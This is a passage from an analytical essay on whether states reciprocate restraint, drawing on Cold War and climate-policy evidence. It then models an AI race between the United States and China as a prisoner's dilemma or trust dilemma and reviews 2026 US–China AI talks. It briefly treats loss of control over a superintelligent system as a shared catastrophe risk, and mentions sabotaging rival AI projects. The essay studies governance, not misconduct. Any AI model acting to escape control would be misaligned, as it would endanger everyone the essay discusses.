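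This evidence comes from actual governments with a great deal at stake, but it mostly covers things they did to each other, such as making threats or signing agreements, rather than contributions to a public good. The scores also put hostility and cooperation on the same scale, and American actions towards the Soviet Union were uniformly hostile in the early Cold War. Two states that responded only to each other's insults would therefore appear to reciprocate, even if neither had ever returned a favour. Newspapers miss secret actions, and a crisis that alarmed both governments could make them appear to be responding to each other.

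The end of the Cold War is also hard to interpret because reciprocity may explain only part of it. Goldstein and Freeman suggested that the Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev had deliberately followed a larger version of what the psychologist Charles Osgood called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one side makes a series of small concessions on its own and invites the other to return them. Their account fits the view that the change began in Soviet domestic politics, with the "new thinking" of Gorbachev's circle. If that view is right, reciprocity may explain how the United States responded to Soviet concessions but not why the concessions began.

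### Do citizens want their country to wait for others?

Governments often say they will cut emissions only if others do. In 1997, the US Senate resolved that the United States should not sign a climate agreement unless it required new commitments from developing countries in the same period. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) used surveys from 26 countries to see whether citizens think the same way.

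| Survey | Act whatever others do | Act only if others do | Don't act, whatever others do | Act only if others don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 12 European countries, 2009 | 79% | 21% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 16 countries, before the 2009 Copenhagen conference | 86% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| United States, average of nine surveys, 2002–2013 | 80% | 13% | 7% | Not asked |

At face value, these answers imply that conditional cooperators are far rarer among citizens than among laboratory subjects. But people who fill in a contribution table may have to pay the amounts they enter, while a survey answer costs nothing. Tingley and Tomz checked whether people gave these answers because they imagined climate policy would be free. That doesn't seem to be the reason, since in the 16-country survey those who expected higher energy prices were at least as willing to act unconditionally as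 those who did not. Still, their answers would not make them pay those prices.

The wording also matters, because the question for the United States and Europe contrasted doing "as much as it can" with doing only as much as others. Someone who wants a modest effort that grows when other countries do more would have had trouble choosing between them.

Tingley and Tomz therefore asked 708 American online workers a set of questions more like a contribution table. Each worker said what the United States should do if most other countries increased their use of fossil fuels a lot or a little, kept it the same, or reduced it a little or a lot. Tingley and Tomz scored the answers from −100 for a large American increase to 100 for a large American cut.

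The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. It stayed near 53 if they burned more. So the average American schedule starts high, rises when others do more and does not fall when they do less.

Individuals varied a good deal around this average. Fifty-five percent gave the same answer in every case, 23 percent consistently did more when others did more, and 5 percent did the opposite. The remaining 17 percent fitted no simple pattern. Some of those who did the opposite described crowding out when they explained their answers, saying that the United States should make up for other countries' pollution, or could relax if others took care of the problem.

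The online workers were more liberal than Americans in general, though the results were broadly similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Thirty-five percent of respondents chose a large cut every time. That was the top of the scale, so they could not show that foreign cuts would make them want to do more. They could have chosen a smaller cut in response to foreign pollution, but did not.

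Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, found a similar asymmetry in survey experiments in China and the United States. People who learned that other countries had cut emissions became more supportive of further action at home. News that others had increased their emissions did not always reduce that support. Whether people wanted to respond in kind depended on which country had changed its emissions and on what their own country had done before.

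Arguments against acting alone do reduce support for it somewhat. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer surveyed about 1,200 people each in the United States and India, as Takemura reports in *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action*. Some of the Americans read that their country produced only a fifth of the world's carbon emissions and so could not solve the problem by itself. Such arguments lowered support for unilateral action from 72 to 60 percent in the United States, but only from 60 to 58 percent in India.

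People may also prefer an agreement with many members but still accept one with fewer. In an experiment by Bechtel and Scheve in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, some respondents favoured climate agreements that included more countries. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed the data and found that this preference was about as strong for expensive agreements as for cheap ones.

### Would voters carry out the threat?

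A government that plays tit for tat must be ready to stop cooperating when its partner does. In a democracy, the threat to stop is more believable if voters would support carrying it out, but the American answers suggest that few would.

Tingley and Tomz told the same online workers about a country that had said it would burn less fossil fuel and then burned much more. They told about half of the workers that the country had made its promise in a treaty. The workers could choose any number of responses.

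| What the United States should do | The country only said it would cut | The country signed a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Burn more fossil fuel itself | 3% | 2% |
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Nothing | 19% | 11% |

Respondents were far more willing to punish the country through trade or public criticism than to copy what it did. A treaty raised support for cutting off trade by 14 percentage points, even though the country behaved the same way. A treaty promise may therefore help bind a state even without a court to enforce it, because breaking the promise makes foreign voters more willing to retaliate.

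Survey answers probably exaggerate how much people would put up with. Cutting off trade would cost American companies and consumers money, but respondents were told only that the two countries traded heavily.

Conditional promises seem to do little to win over voters abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges by other governments increased public support for ambitious climate policy. A country that asked for money or technology in return for doing more gained foreign support for such transfers only if it also made an ambitious unconditional pledge.

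This is a problem for matching commitments, which in theory work even if the other country's voters don't admire them. But if governments need public support to respond, a conditional offer may get a weaker response than the theory predicts. The conditions in actual climate pledges mostly concern money and technology anyway. *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (2019) reports that the least developed countries and small island states attach conditions more often than other countries do.

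### Groups and experienced negotiators

A cabinet may not reciprocate even if citizens and students do. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Groups playing against groups were generally more competitive than individuals playing against individuals, which the review attributes to greater greed and fear of the other side. The gap was wider when group members had to reach a joint decision and when the two sides' interests conflicted sharply.

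The gap between groups and individuals was narrower against an opponent programmed to reciprocate than against one that always cooperated. This suggests that groups respond better when an opponent's cooperation depends on their own. If they simply liked to return cooperation, they should have returned unconditional cooperation too. However, the comparison measures groups only relative to individuals, so it can't show how far groups exploited the opponent that always cooperated.

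Experience does not seem to make people as selfish as the players in economic theory. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 people from policy and business who had worked on international diplomacy or policy strategy for an average of 21 years. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A selfish player would accept any positive offer. The experienced negotiators were more likely than students and members of the public to refuse low offers.

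If negotiators behave this way at work, a country could reject a matching offer that would leave it better off because the offer mainly benefits the country making it. But refusing an unfair share is different from matching a contribution, and the refusals might reflect a professional habit of holding out for more. The negotiators were also playing for themselves, whereas an official who turns down a poor offer on a country's behalf has to explain the loss to someone.

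### Is free riding the problem in climate policy?

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that climate policy depends mainly on a fight within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, such as coal and oil companies and the places that depend on them. In their account, these groups want much the same policy whatever other countries do. Aklin and Mildenberger think political scientists are mistaken in usually blaming free riding for how little governments do about climate change.

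They argue that if free riding were the main obstacle, governments would make their policies depend on each other's and would do nothing without an agreement that limits free riding. They find neither pattern in the record.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action predict neither of these things, so the test can't count against those models. In the two-country example, each country contributes 4 without any agreement, so free riding leads to too little action rather than none. If one country raises its contribution to 6, the other cuts back to 3, which is the reverse of reciprocity. Free riding is therefore compatible with governments taking some action on their own and not matching each other.

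In their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their position. They have a point, because surviving a bad test does not support a theory. A better test would be to check whether countries do less when others do more, as the two-country model predicts.

The Paris Agreement makes such a test possible, because governments set emissions targets in 2015 and were expected to strengthen them by 2021. Of the 112 countries whose targets can be compared, 73 strengthened them, 9 left them unchanged and 30 weakened them. If a country's partners had set strong targets, free riding predicts that its new target would be weaker, conditional cooperation predicts that it would be stronger, and domestic conflict predicts no connection between the two.

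After accounting for the strength of their own first target, countries set stronger targets in 2021 if the countries with which they share many memberships in international organisations had set strong ones in 2015. The same was true of trading partners. If their 2015 targets were one percentage point stronger, a country's new target was about one point stronger too, with a range of 0.4 to 1.6 points. The link through trade largely disappeared after accounting for shared memberships, but it never became negative. We would expect a negative link if countries had relaxed their targets to gain an advantage over their competitors.

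This looks more like reciprocity than free riding, but the evidence is far from conclusive. Countries that belong to the same organisations have a lot else in common. They may have strengthened their targets because renewable energy became cheaper for all of them, or because they learned from each other that climate policy was less costly than they had feared. When the comparison allows for regional differences, the connection through shared memberships is about as large but no longer statistically significant. Targets are also only promises, which governments can break without penalty under the Paris Agreement.

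Domestic conflict and reciprocity can also work together. A steel company that pays for its emissions competes with foreign companies that may not, so it has more reason to fight a carbon price if other countries have none. Similar rules abroad would remove that reason, though a coal company would still object. In a related criticism of opinion surveys, Steffen Kallbekken, a climate researcher whom Takemura quotes, says that political feasibility depends on industry as well as the public. Other countries' cuts may therefore influence a government mainly through its industries, even if most of its voters would act anyway.

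### A strategy, a promise or a preference?

Of the three meanings of "I will if you will", reciprocity as a strategy in a continuing relationship has the most direct evidence from states. The great powers responded to each other's actions during the Cold War, and the Paris targets fit a similar pattern, although common causes could explain part of both patterns.

States also make binding promises that depend on what others do. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 states had joined, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders. The protocol shows that governments will accept a common commitment with a threshold, but it doesn't test whether they would promise each other a matching factor and keep the promise. The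 evidence for that still comes from theory or the laboratory.

Only individuals have shown a preference for matching others when there is nothing to gain from it. Voters and negotiators may well bring this preference into politics, but nobody has isolated it in a government's behaviour. Reuben and Suetens isolated it in laboratory subjects by asking them what they would do in the last round. Governments rarely face a last round with each other, so a government that returns another's restraint nearly always stands to gain from future cooperation.

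## Does AI restraint have the payoffs of a public good?

Whether or not a government wants to return another's restraint, it will also consider what it gains from its own. A country that holds back from developing more capable AI lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone, such as people losing control of a system far more intelligent than they are. It can't keep that benefit to itself, so to this extent restraint is a public good, like a cut in emissions.

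A country that restrains its AI development gives up some of the benefits of better AI, such as economic growth or new medicines, and may also fall behind a rival. In the two-country example, a country that contributes has less wealth left but doesn't give the other any power over it. But a country that falls behind in AI development also gives its rival an advantage.

Some analysts doubt that restraint makes anyone safer. In her essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps makes the case that faster development could stabilize relations between states. If so, a state that held back would give something up, as a contributor to a public good does, but other states would not benefit.

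### Does every effort count, or only the smallest?

In the two-country example, only the sum of the contributions matters. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods work differently. If each household on an island builds the stretch of dyke along its own land, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Economists call this a weakest-link public good, because the smallest contribution determines how much protection everyone gets.

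Suppose the two countries with wealth 12 face a good of this kind, and the supply is twice the smaller contribution. Each country's payoff is then

(12 − own contribution) × 2 × (smaller contribution).

A country gains nothing by giving more than the other. Its best response is to match the other's contribution up to 6, and to give 6 if the other gives more. Any equal pair of contributions from 0 to 6 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If both give 4, each gets 64, and if both give 6, each gets 72, as before. But if one country commits to 6, the other now gives 6 as well, instead of the 3 it gave when contributions added up.

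Neutrality depends on contributions being added together. If one country loses 2 units of wealth and contributes 2 less, the other can make up the difference exactly. With a weakest-link good, neither country can make up for a shortfall by the other. If they have wealth 10 and 14, the poorer one will contribute no more than 5, so contributions in the best equilibrium fall from 6 each to 5 each.

AI safety may be closer to the weakest-link case. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone, since a single uncontrolled system could be enough for a catastrophe. But if each additional project adds its own risk of an accident, every country's restraint helps. In research on how to control AI, the best effort may matter more than the smallest, because one country's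 discovery can protect everyone if others adopt it.

### One game, two dilemmas

A game between two countries shows why this matters. Each country chooses whether to race or restrain itself. If there is no disaster, a country that races alone gets 10 and the other gets 0, while two countries that make the same choice get 5 each. If there is a disaster, both get −10. The probability of disaster is 0.4 if both race, p if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

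Mutual restraint therefore pays 5 each. If both race, each can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. A country that races alone can expect

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 10 = 10 − 20p,

and the country that restrains itself while the other races can expect −10p.

| p | Racing alone pays | Restraining alone pays | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | −0.5 | Race | Restrain |
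| 0.15 | 7 | −1.5 | Race | Race |
| 0.2 | 6 | −2 | Race | Race |
| 0.3 | 4 | −3 | Restrain | Race |
| 0.4 | 2 | −4 | Restrain | Race |

At p = 0.15, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. At p = 0.3, racing alone has a lower payoff than mutual restraint, so each country prefers to restrain itself if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. Political scientists call this a trust dilemma, and game theorists call it a stag hunt. The switch comes at p = 0.25, where racing alone has a payoff of 5, the same as mutual restraint.

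The value of p also describes how the two countries' efforts combine. At 0.2, each country that restrains itself lowers the danger by the same amount, so the efforts add up. At 0.4, a lone racer is as dangerous as two, which is the weakest-link case. The closer p is to 0.4, the less tempting it is to break a mutual pause.

The switching point depends on the other payoffs too. If each country gives up benefits worth 1 under mutual restraint, racing alone remains tempting until p reaches 0.3. If the leader gets only 8 and the other country 2, the temptation ends when p reaches about 0.17. Analysts disagree about how large the prize is. As Rendall and colleagues report, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, which would limit what a leader could gain. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

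If the disaster were worse and left each country with −100, a country would no longer gain by racing alone once p reached about 0.045. For p between that value and 0.37, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that raced, because a second racer would increase the danger too much.

### Which of the two is the AI race?

People who expect a race usually stress how much the leader would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, so any arms control agreement would be unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, quotes both him and Hunter Ash. Ash argues that a state can hold nuclear weapons in reserve, but building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people, amounts to using it. He says a country that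 had held back could not retaliate, and concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

The essay replies with a model similar to the game above. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, winning is worth W and disaster costs D. Racing alone then pays only if the probability of disaster is below

W / (W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10 percent. It reaches 50 percent only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. How bad losing would be does not affect the limit, because a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause is choosing between leading and staying level, and it does not lose in either case.

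But the cost of losing does affect how much a country must trust its rival. At p = 0.3, restraint is the better choice only if the country thinks its rival is at least 67 percent likely to do the same. If being left behind were worth −5 instead of 0, that threshold would rise to 85 percent. So Ash's worry that a rival might build AGI in secret is a good reason for mistrust even if the race is a trust dilemma.

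Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think much less trust would be enough. The case for racing assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and they argue that if this is true, racing is extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack before the system was finished. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could use it to overturn democracy at home.

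In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each state and mutual defection 1, while a state that defects alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will. That is why they conclude that verification could be "far from perfect". But their conclusion depends on the large gap between 10 and 2. In the game above, at p = 0.3, mutual restraint is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 4, so small doubts matter much more.

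The threat to democracy at home also differs from the other two dangers because it falls on the country that races, so avoiding it is a private benefit of restraint. At p = 0.15, if any country that raced suffered a private loss of slightly more than 2, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Repeated play, preemptive strikes and the possibility of powerful new weapons all make the competition worse. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control.

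So Root and the defenders of the trust dilemma may disagree less about strategy than about how dangerous AI is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make this explicit by putting both possibilities in a single condition. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the more cautious one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost of c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

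(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and a coordination game with the structure of a trust dilemma when c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.1, that gain is 4, so the countries can sustain mutual caution only if they put the shared cost above 4.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same estimate of the danger. If one government believes that p is 0.15 and the other believes it is 0.3, the first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it will race too if it knows what the first believes.

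### When does a rival speed up, and when does it slow down?

A rival's response to restraint depends on how that restraint changes what the rival gains by racing. In the game, a country gains 10p − 1 by racing if its rival races, and 5 − 20p if its rival restrains itself. The two gains are equal at p = 0.2, where each racer adds the same danger. One country's choice then doesn't affect what the other gains by racing, just as a free rider in the token game gained 12 tokens whatever the others did.

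When p is below 0.2, restraint by one country makes racing more attractive to the other. At p = 0.15, it raises the rival's gain from racing from 0.5 to 2. The rival would race either way, but might race faster if it could choose its speed. At p = 0.05, the rival would race only if the first country held back, because that restraint would remove most of the danger and let the rival take the lead at little risk. This crowding out gives each country a reason to be the first to commit to racing.

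When p is above 0.2, one state's restraint makes racing less attractive to its rival. At p = 0.3, the rival's gain from racing falls from 2 to −1, because most of the remaining danger depends on what the rival itself does. If the rival can see the restraint and expects it to last, it will slow down. When p is between 0.2 and 0.25, restraint reduces the gain from racing, but not enough to change the rival's choice.

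Copying can also start a race, because in a trust dilemma a country that expects its rival to race has reason enough to race too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and attribute much of the talk of a race to American companies and officials. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if that talk takes hold.

The response also depends on which state is ahead. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between racing and pausing for safety. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both, a rough estimate based on expert surveys. When the states are equally capable, the risk in the model is 15 percent if both race and about 12 percent if only one does, since a lone racer usually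 wins. The model is therefore close to the weakest-link case.

Suppose the winner takes everything and greater capability usually decides the race. If two equally matched states consider catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each will pause if the other does. If they consider it at least about 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if the other races. Between these values, they face a trust dilemma, in which each will pause only if it expects the other to. If the loser keeps 30 percent of what a winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

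Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 90 percent of the time when both race or both pause, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader prefers to pause whatever the other state does. But if the leader pauses, the other state can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. In their model, the leader's restraint leads to mutual restraint only if the state that is behind also fears catastrophe enough to give up its best chance of catching up.

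Aschenbrenner wants a large lead for a different reason, so that the leader could use part of it to make AI safe. In the game, this would mean a low p when the careful country races alone. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would first have to gain that lead without provoking a preventive war, and then choose safety over dominance. The leader may also have no time to spare if the rival keeps racing.

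### What can a promise to match add?

Matching here means promising to restrain yourself if your rival does and to race if it doesn't. A rival that believes the promise expects 5 if it restrains itself and −1 if it races, so it restrains itself at every value of p. What makes the promise believable depends on the game.

At p = 0.15, once the rival had committed to restraint, the country that made the promise would earn 7 by racing and 5 by holding back, so its promise to hold back must be binding. Its threat to race if the rival races doesn't need to be binding, because it would prefer to race in that case anyway. At p = 0.05, the threat must be binding too, because the country would prefer to hold back even if the rival raced.

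At p = 0.3, both parts of the promise are in the country's own interest. Matching then mainly provides reassurance, and evidence of compliance can substitute for enforcement. One country could restrain itself first and let the other follow. It would get 5 if the other country saw and believed its restraint, but −3 if the other raced.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification. They think it is feasible because building superintelligence would need huge data centres that other states could observe. If they are right about commitments, a promise to match restraint could help great powers in a trust dilemma but would probably not hold in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would need enforcement.

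In a long relationship, two states could enforce a promise of restraint by each ending its own restraint if the other cheats. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI ends the game, and the loser may then have no chance to retaliate. In their repeated version, countries earn something from incremental progress in every round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the threat of retaliation can sustain caution, provided that mutual caution earns countries more per round than mutual acceleration. If mutual acceleration earns more, a later arrival of AGI doesn't help sustain caution.

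Matching is harder still under Subversion. If a safe win is worth 1, the state that is behind expects 0.10 from a mutual pause, 0.18 from racing alone and −0.22 from racing against a leader that races too. The leader could therefore deter it with a believable threat to resume racing. But once the trailing state is racing, the leader expects 0.57 if it stays paused and only 0.47 if it resumes racing. To make its threat believable, the leader would have to bind itself to a response that leaves it worse off and increases the danger to both states.

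A country might instead threaten to stop its rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. At p = 0.15, if successful sabotage would leave a lone racer with nothing, a 30 percent chance of success would lower the racer's expected payoff from 7 to 4.9, just below the payoff from mutual restraint. The country making the threat would not have to join the race. But it isn't clear that cyberattacks could stop a large project, and an attack on data centres could start a war.

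Two countries that match each other's restraint also have to consider everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If the danger depends on the least careful developer, the first two countries could give up their lead and still lose most of the safety they wanted in return because a third country keeps racing.

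## What should we expect if states match each other's AI restraint?

No two states have publicly agreed to match each other's restraint in developing AI, so we have no direct evidence of how they would behave if they did. We can only predict their behavior from models, experiments on individuals, or how states have treated each other on other issues. A prediction is more useful if we can name an observation that would count against it.

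### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China lead in AI, so matching would probably have to start with them. In 2026 neither offered to slow down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). He apparently said this at a Breitbart News event on 8 September, where he also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

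Bessent's remark fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because he didn't say what the United States would do if China paused. President Trump came closer to answering that on 26 September, when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He seems to value the lead more than anything China might offer in return for a US slowdown, although a leader who expects to bargain might say the same.

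When American company heads called for a slowdown in September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chinese AI experts were still rejecting the idea in December. But the Chinese government does not dismiss the danger. Its cyberspace regulator issued an updated safety framework that stresses the need to watch for a loss of control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

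After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange in November. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

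Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he announced that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article notes that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons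 to humans.

After the summit, Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). But Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with the AI race, in which he said the United States had to stay ahead. No agreement reported from Shenzhen limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

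### One company matches another

Two American companies came closer to matching. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers and more international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then pledged that his company would do the same, according to ANI (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

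The order of events looks like conditional cooperation, because one party moved first and another followed. But Altman may have wanted outside evaluators anyway, or may not have wanted OpenAI to look less careful than its competitor. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. We would learn more if OpenAI gave its evaluators the same access that Anthropic's have, and still more by seeing how OpenAI responded if Anthropic sent its evaluators away.

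### What would they count, and from where?

States could match computing power, the length of a pause or access for inspectors, and the choice would affect who gives up more. Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing power for AI and plans to have 200 in a year, while the other country has 20 and plans to have 60. Both add capacity at a steady rate.

| What they agree to | Leader after a year | Other country after a year | Leader's advantage |
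|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 60 | 3.3 times |
| Each forgoes 40 units | 160 | 20 | 8 times |
| Each forgoes half of its planned growth | 150 | 40 | 3.8 times |
| Both stop building for six months | 150 | 40 | 3.8 times |
| Both stop building for the whole year | 100 | 20 | 5 times |

Forgoing equal amounts would stop the smaller programme completely, even though it sounds fair. If both countries instead forgo half of their planned growth, each has a reason to exaggerate its plans. If the smaller country announces that it will reach 100 units, half of its announced growth is 40. It could then build up to 60 units, as it had always intended, while the leader gave up 50.

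We should expect governments to announce larger plans, or build faster, once they think talks are near. This prediction comes from a model, not an experiment. In the model's two-country example, a country that hid its willingness to contribute raised its payoff from 72 to 86.4. The incentive should carry over well to AI, because it requires only self-interest and plans that outsiders can't check. The prediction would be wrong if, as talks approached, countries built no faster and completed as large a share of their announced data centres as before. Companies also exaggerate their plans to impress investors, so a change as talks approach would be better evidence than exaggeration alone.

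A pause avoids arguments about future plans, since everyone can start from what already exists. But it restrains only the activities it covers, so if two countries stop building data centres, their researchers can still look for ways to do more with the computers they have.

Access for inspectors is different because it doesn't slow anyone down. Its value is that each country can see what the other is doing. But a country with more advanced methods has more to hide, so an equal number of visits may not seem like an equal exchange. Trump said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

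States will probably still match access or information before they match limits on development, because they give up less by doing so. The September agreement on a channel and Altman's pledge both fit this prediction, but they came before it and so don't test it. An agreed cap on computing power between states that had exchanged neither inspectors nor test results would be evidence against the prediction.

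### Would an announcement be enough?

An announced promise to match is likely to last while states give up little by keeping it, and to fail when one state sees a chance to gain a lasting lead. In laboratory experiments, pledges that players could break did not raise contributions over time, but a uniform commitment helped even without enforcement. No court can enforce a promise between great powers, so a binding promise would need some other penalty, such as lost trade, or a rival that could resume racing in time to prevent a lasting lead.

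In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to pause if its rival does, so evidence that the rival has paused could replace a penalty. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, so one might pause once inspectors confirm that its rival has, while the other might also need the threat of sanctions.

The understanding on military AI is an announced promise of the weakest kind. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not said which operations count as major, or how much a human has to decide. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting.

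We should therefore not expect this understanding to make either military give up a system it wants. If one cancelled such a system and the other followed, without any monitoring or penalty, that would show that announcements are more effective than the experiments suggest. For limits on development, the equivalent evidence would be two states staying within an unmonitored limit even after a discovery gave one of them a chance to get ahead. Outsiders might learn of this only years later, from archives or defectors.

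### Would voters back both halves of the promise?

Voters may support a promise to hold back if a rival does, but not the threat to race if it doesn't.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 80 percent thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China.

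But most Americans also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and few wanted to stop AI altogether, in a September survey of 2,051 adults described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports strong support for American leadership in a survey of 2,000 people.

When polls make people choose between safety and a lead in AI, people tend to put safety first. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. In a June 2024 poll, 50 percent wanted the United States to use its advantage to impose safety restrictions on every country, and 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. TIME's *Voters Value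 Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* notes that the group behind that poll advocates a more cautious path.

These questions measure what people would give up for safety, or how much they want to lead. They don't cover whether the United States should slow down if China did, so we can't use them to estimate how many Americans are conditional cooperators about AI. Researchers could find out by asking each person how much the United States should limit its computing power if China cut its own by nothing, a quarter or a half.

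The nearest evidence is about fossil fuels. Americans wanted to cut their use more when other countries cut theirs, but not to cut less when others burned more. If the same were true of AI, a mutual pause would be popular, but few voters would back the threat to resume racing, and China might not believe that threat. The comparison is poor because a country doesn't gain a military advantage over another by burning more coal. This prediction would be wrong if Americans' support for limits fell sharply when they learned that China was speeding up.

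People's beliefs about who is ahead may matter too. Trump says the United States leads by a wide margin, but the Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans are three times as likely to say China is more advanced as to say the United States is, though many aren't sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead may think a mutual pause would keep it ahead.

### Does restraint invite restraint?

Fewer of the Nottingham students cooperated conditionally in the maintenance game than in the provision game. If officials behave like those students, we should expect a smaller response to a cancelled training run than to a gift of similar value, such as a method for making AI systems safer.

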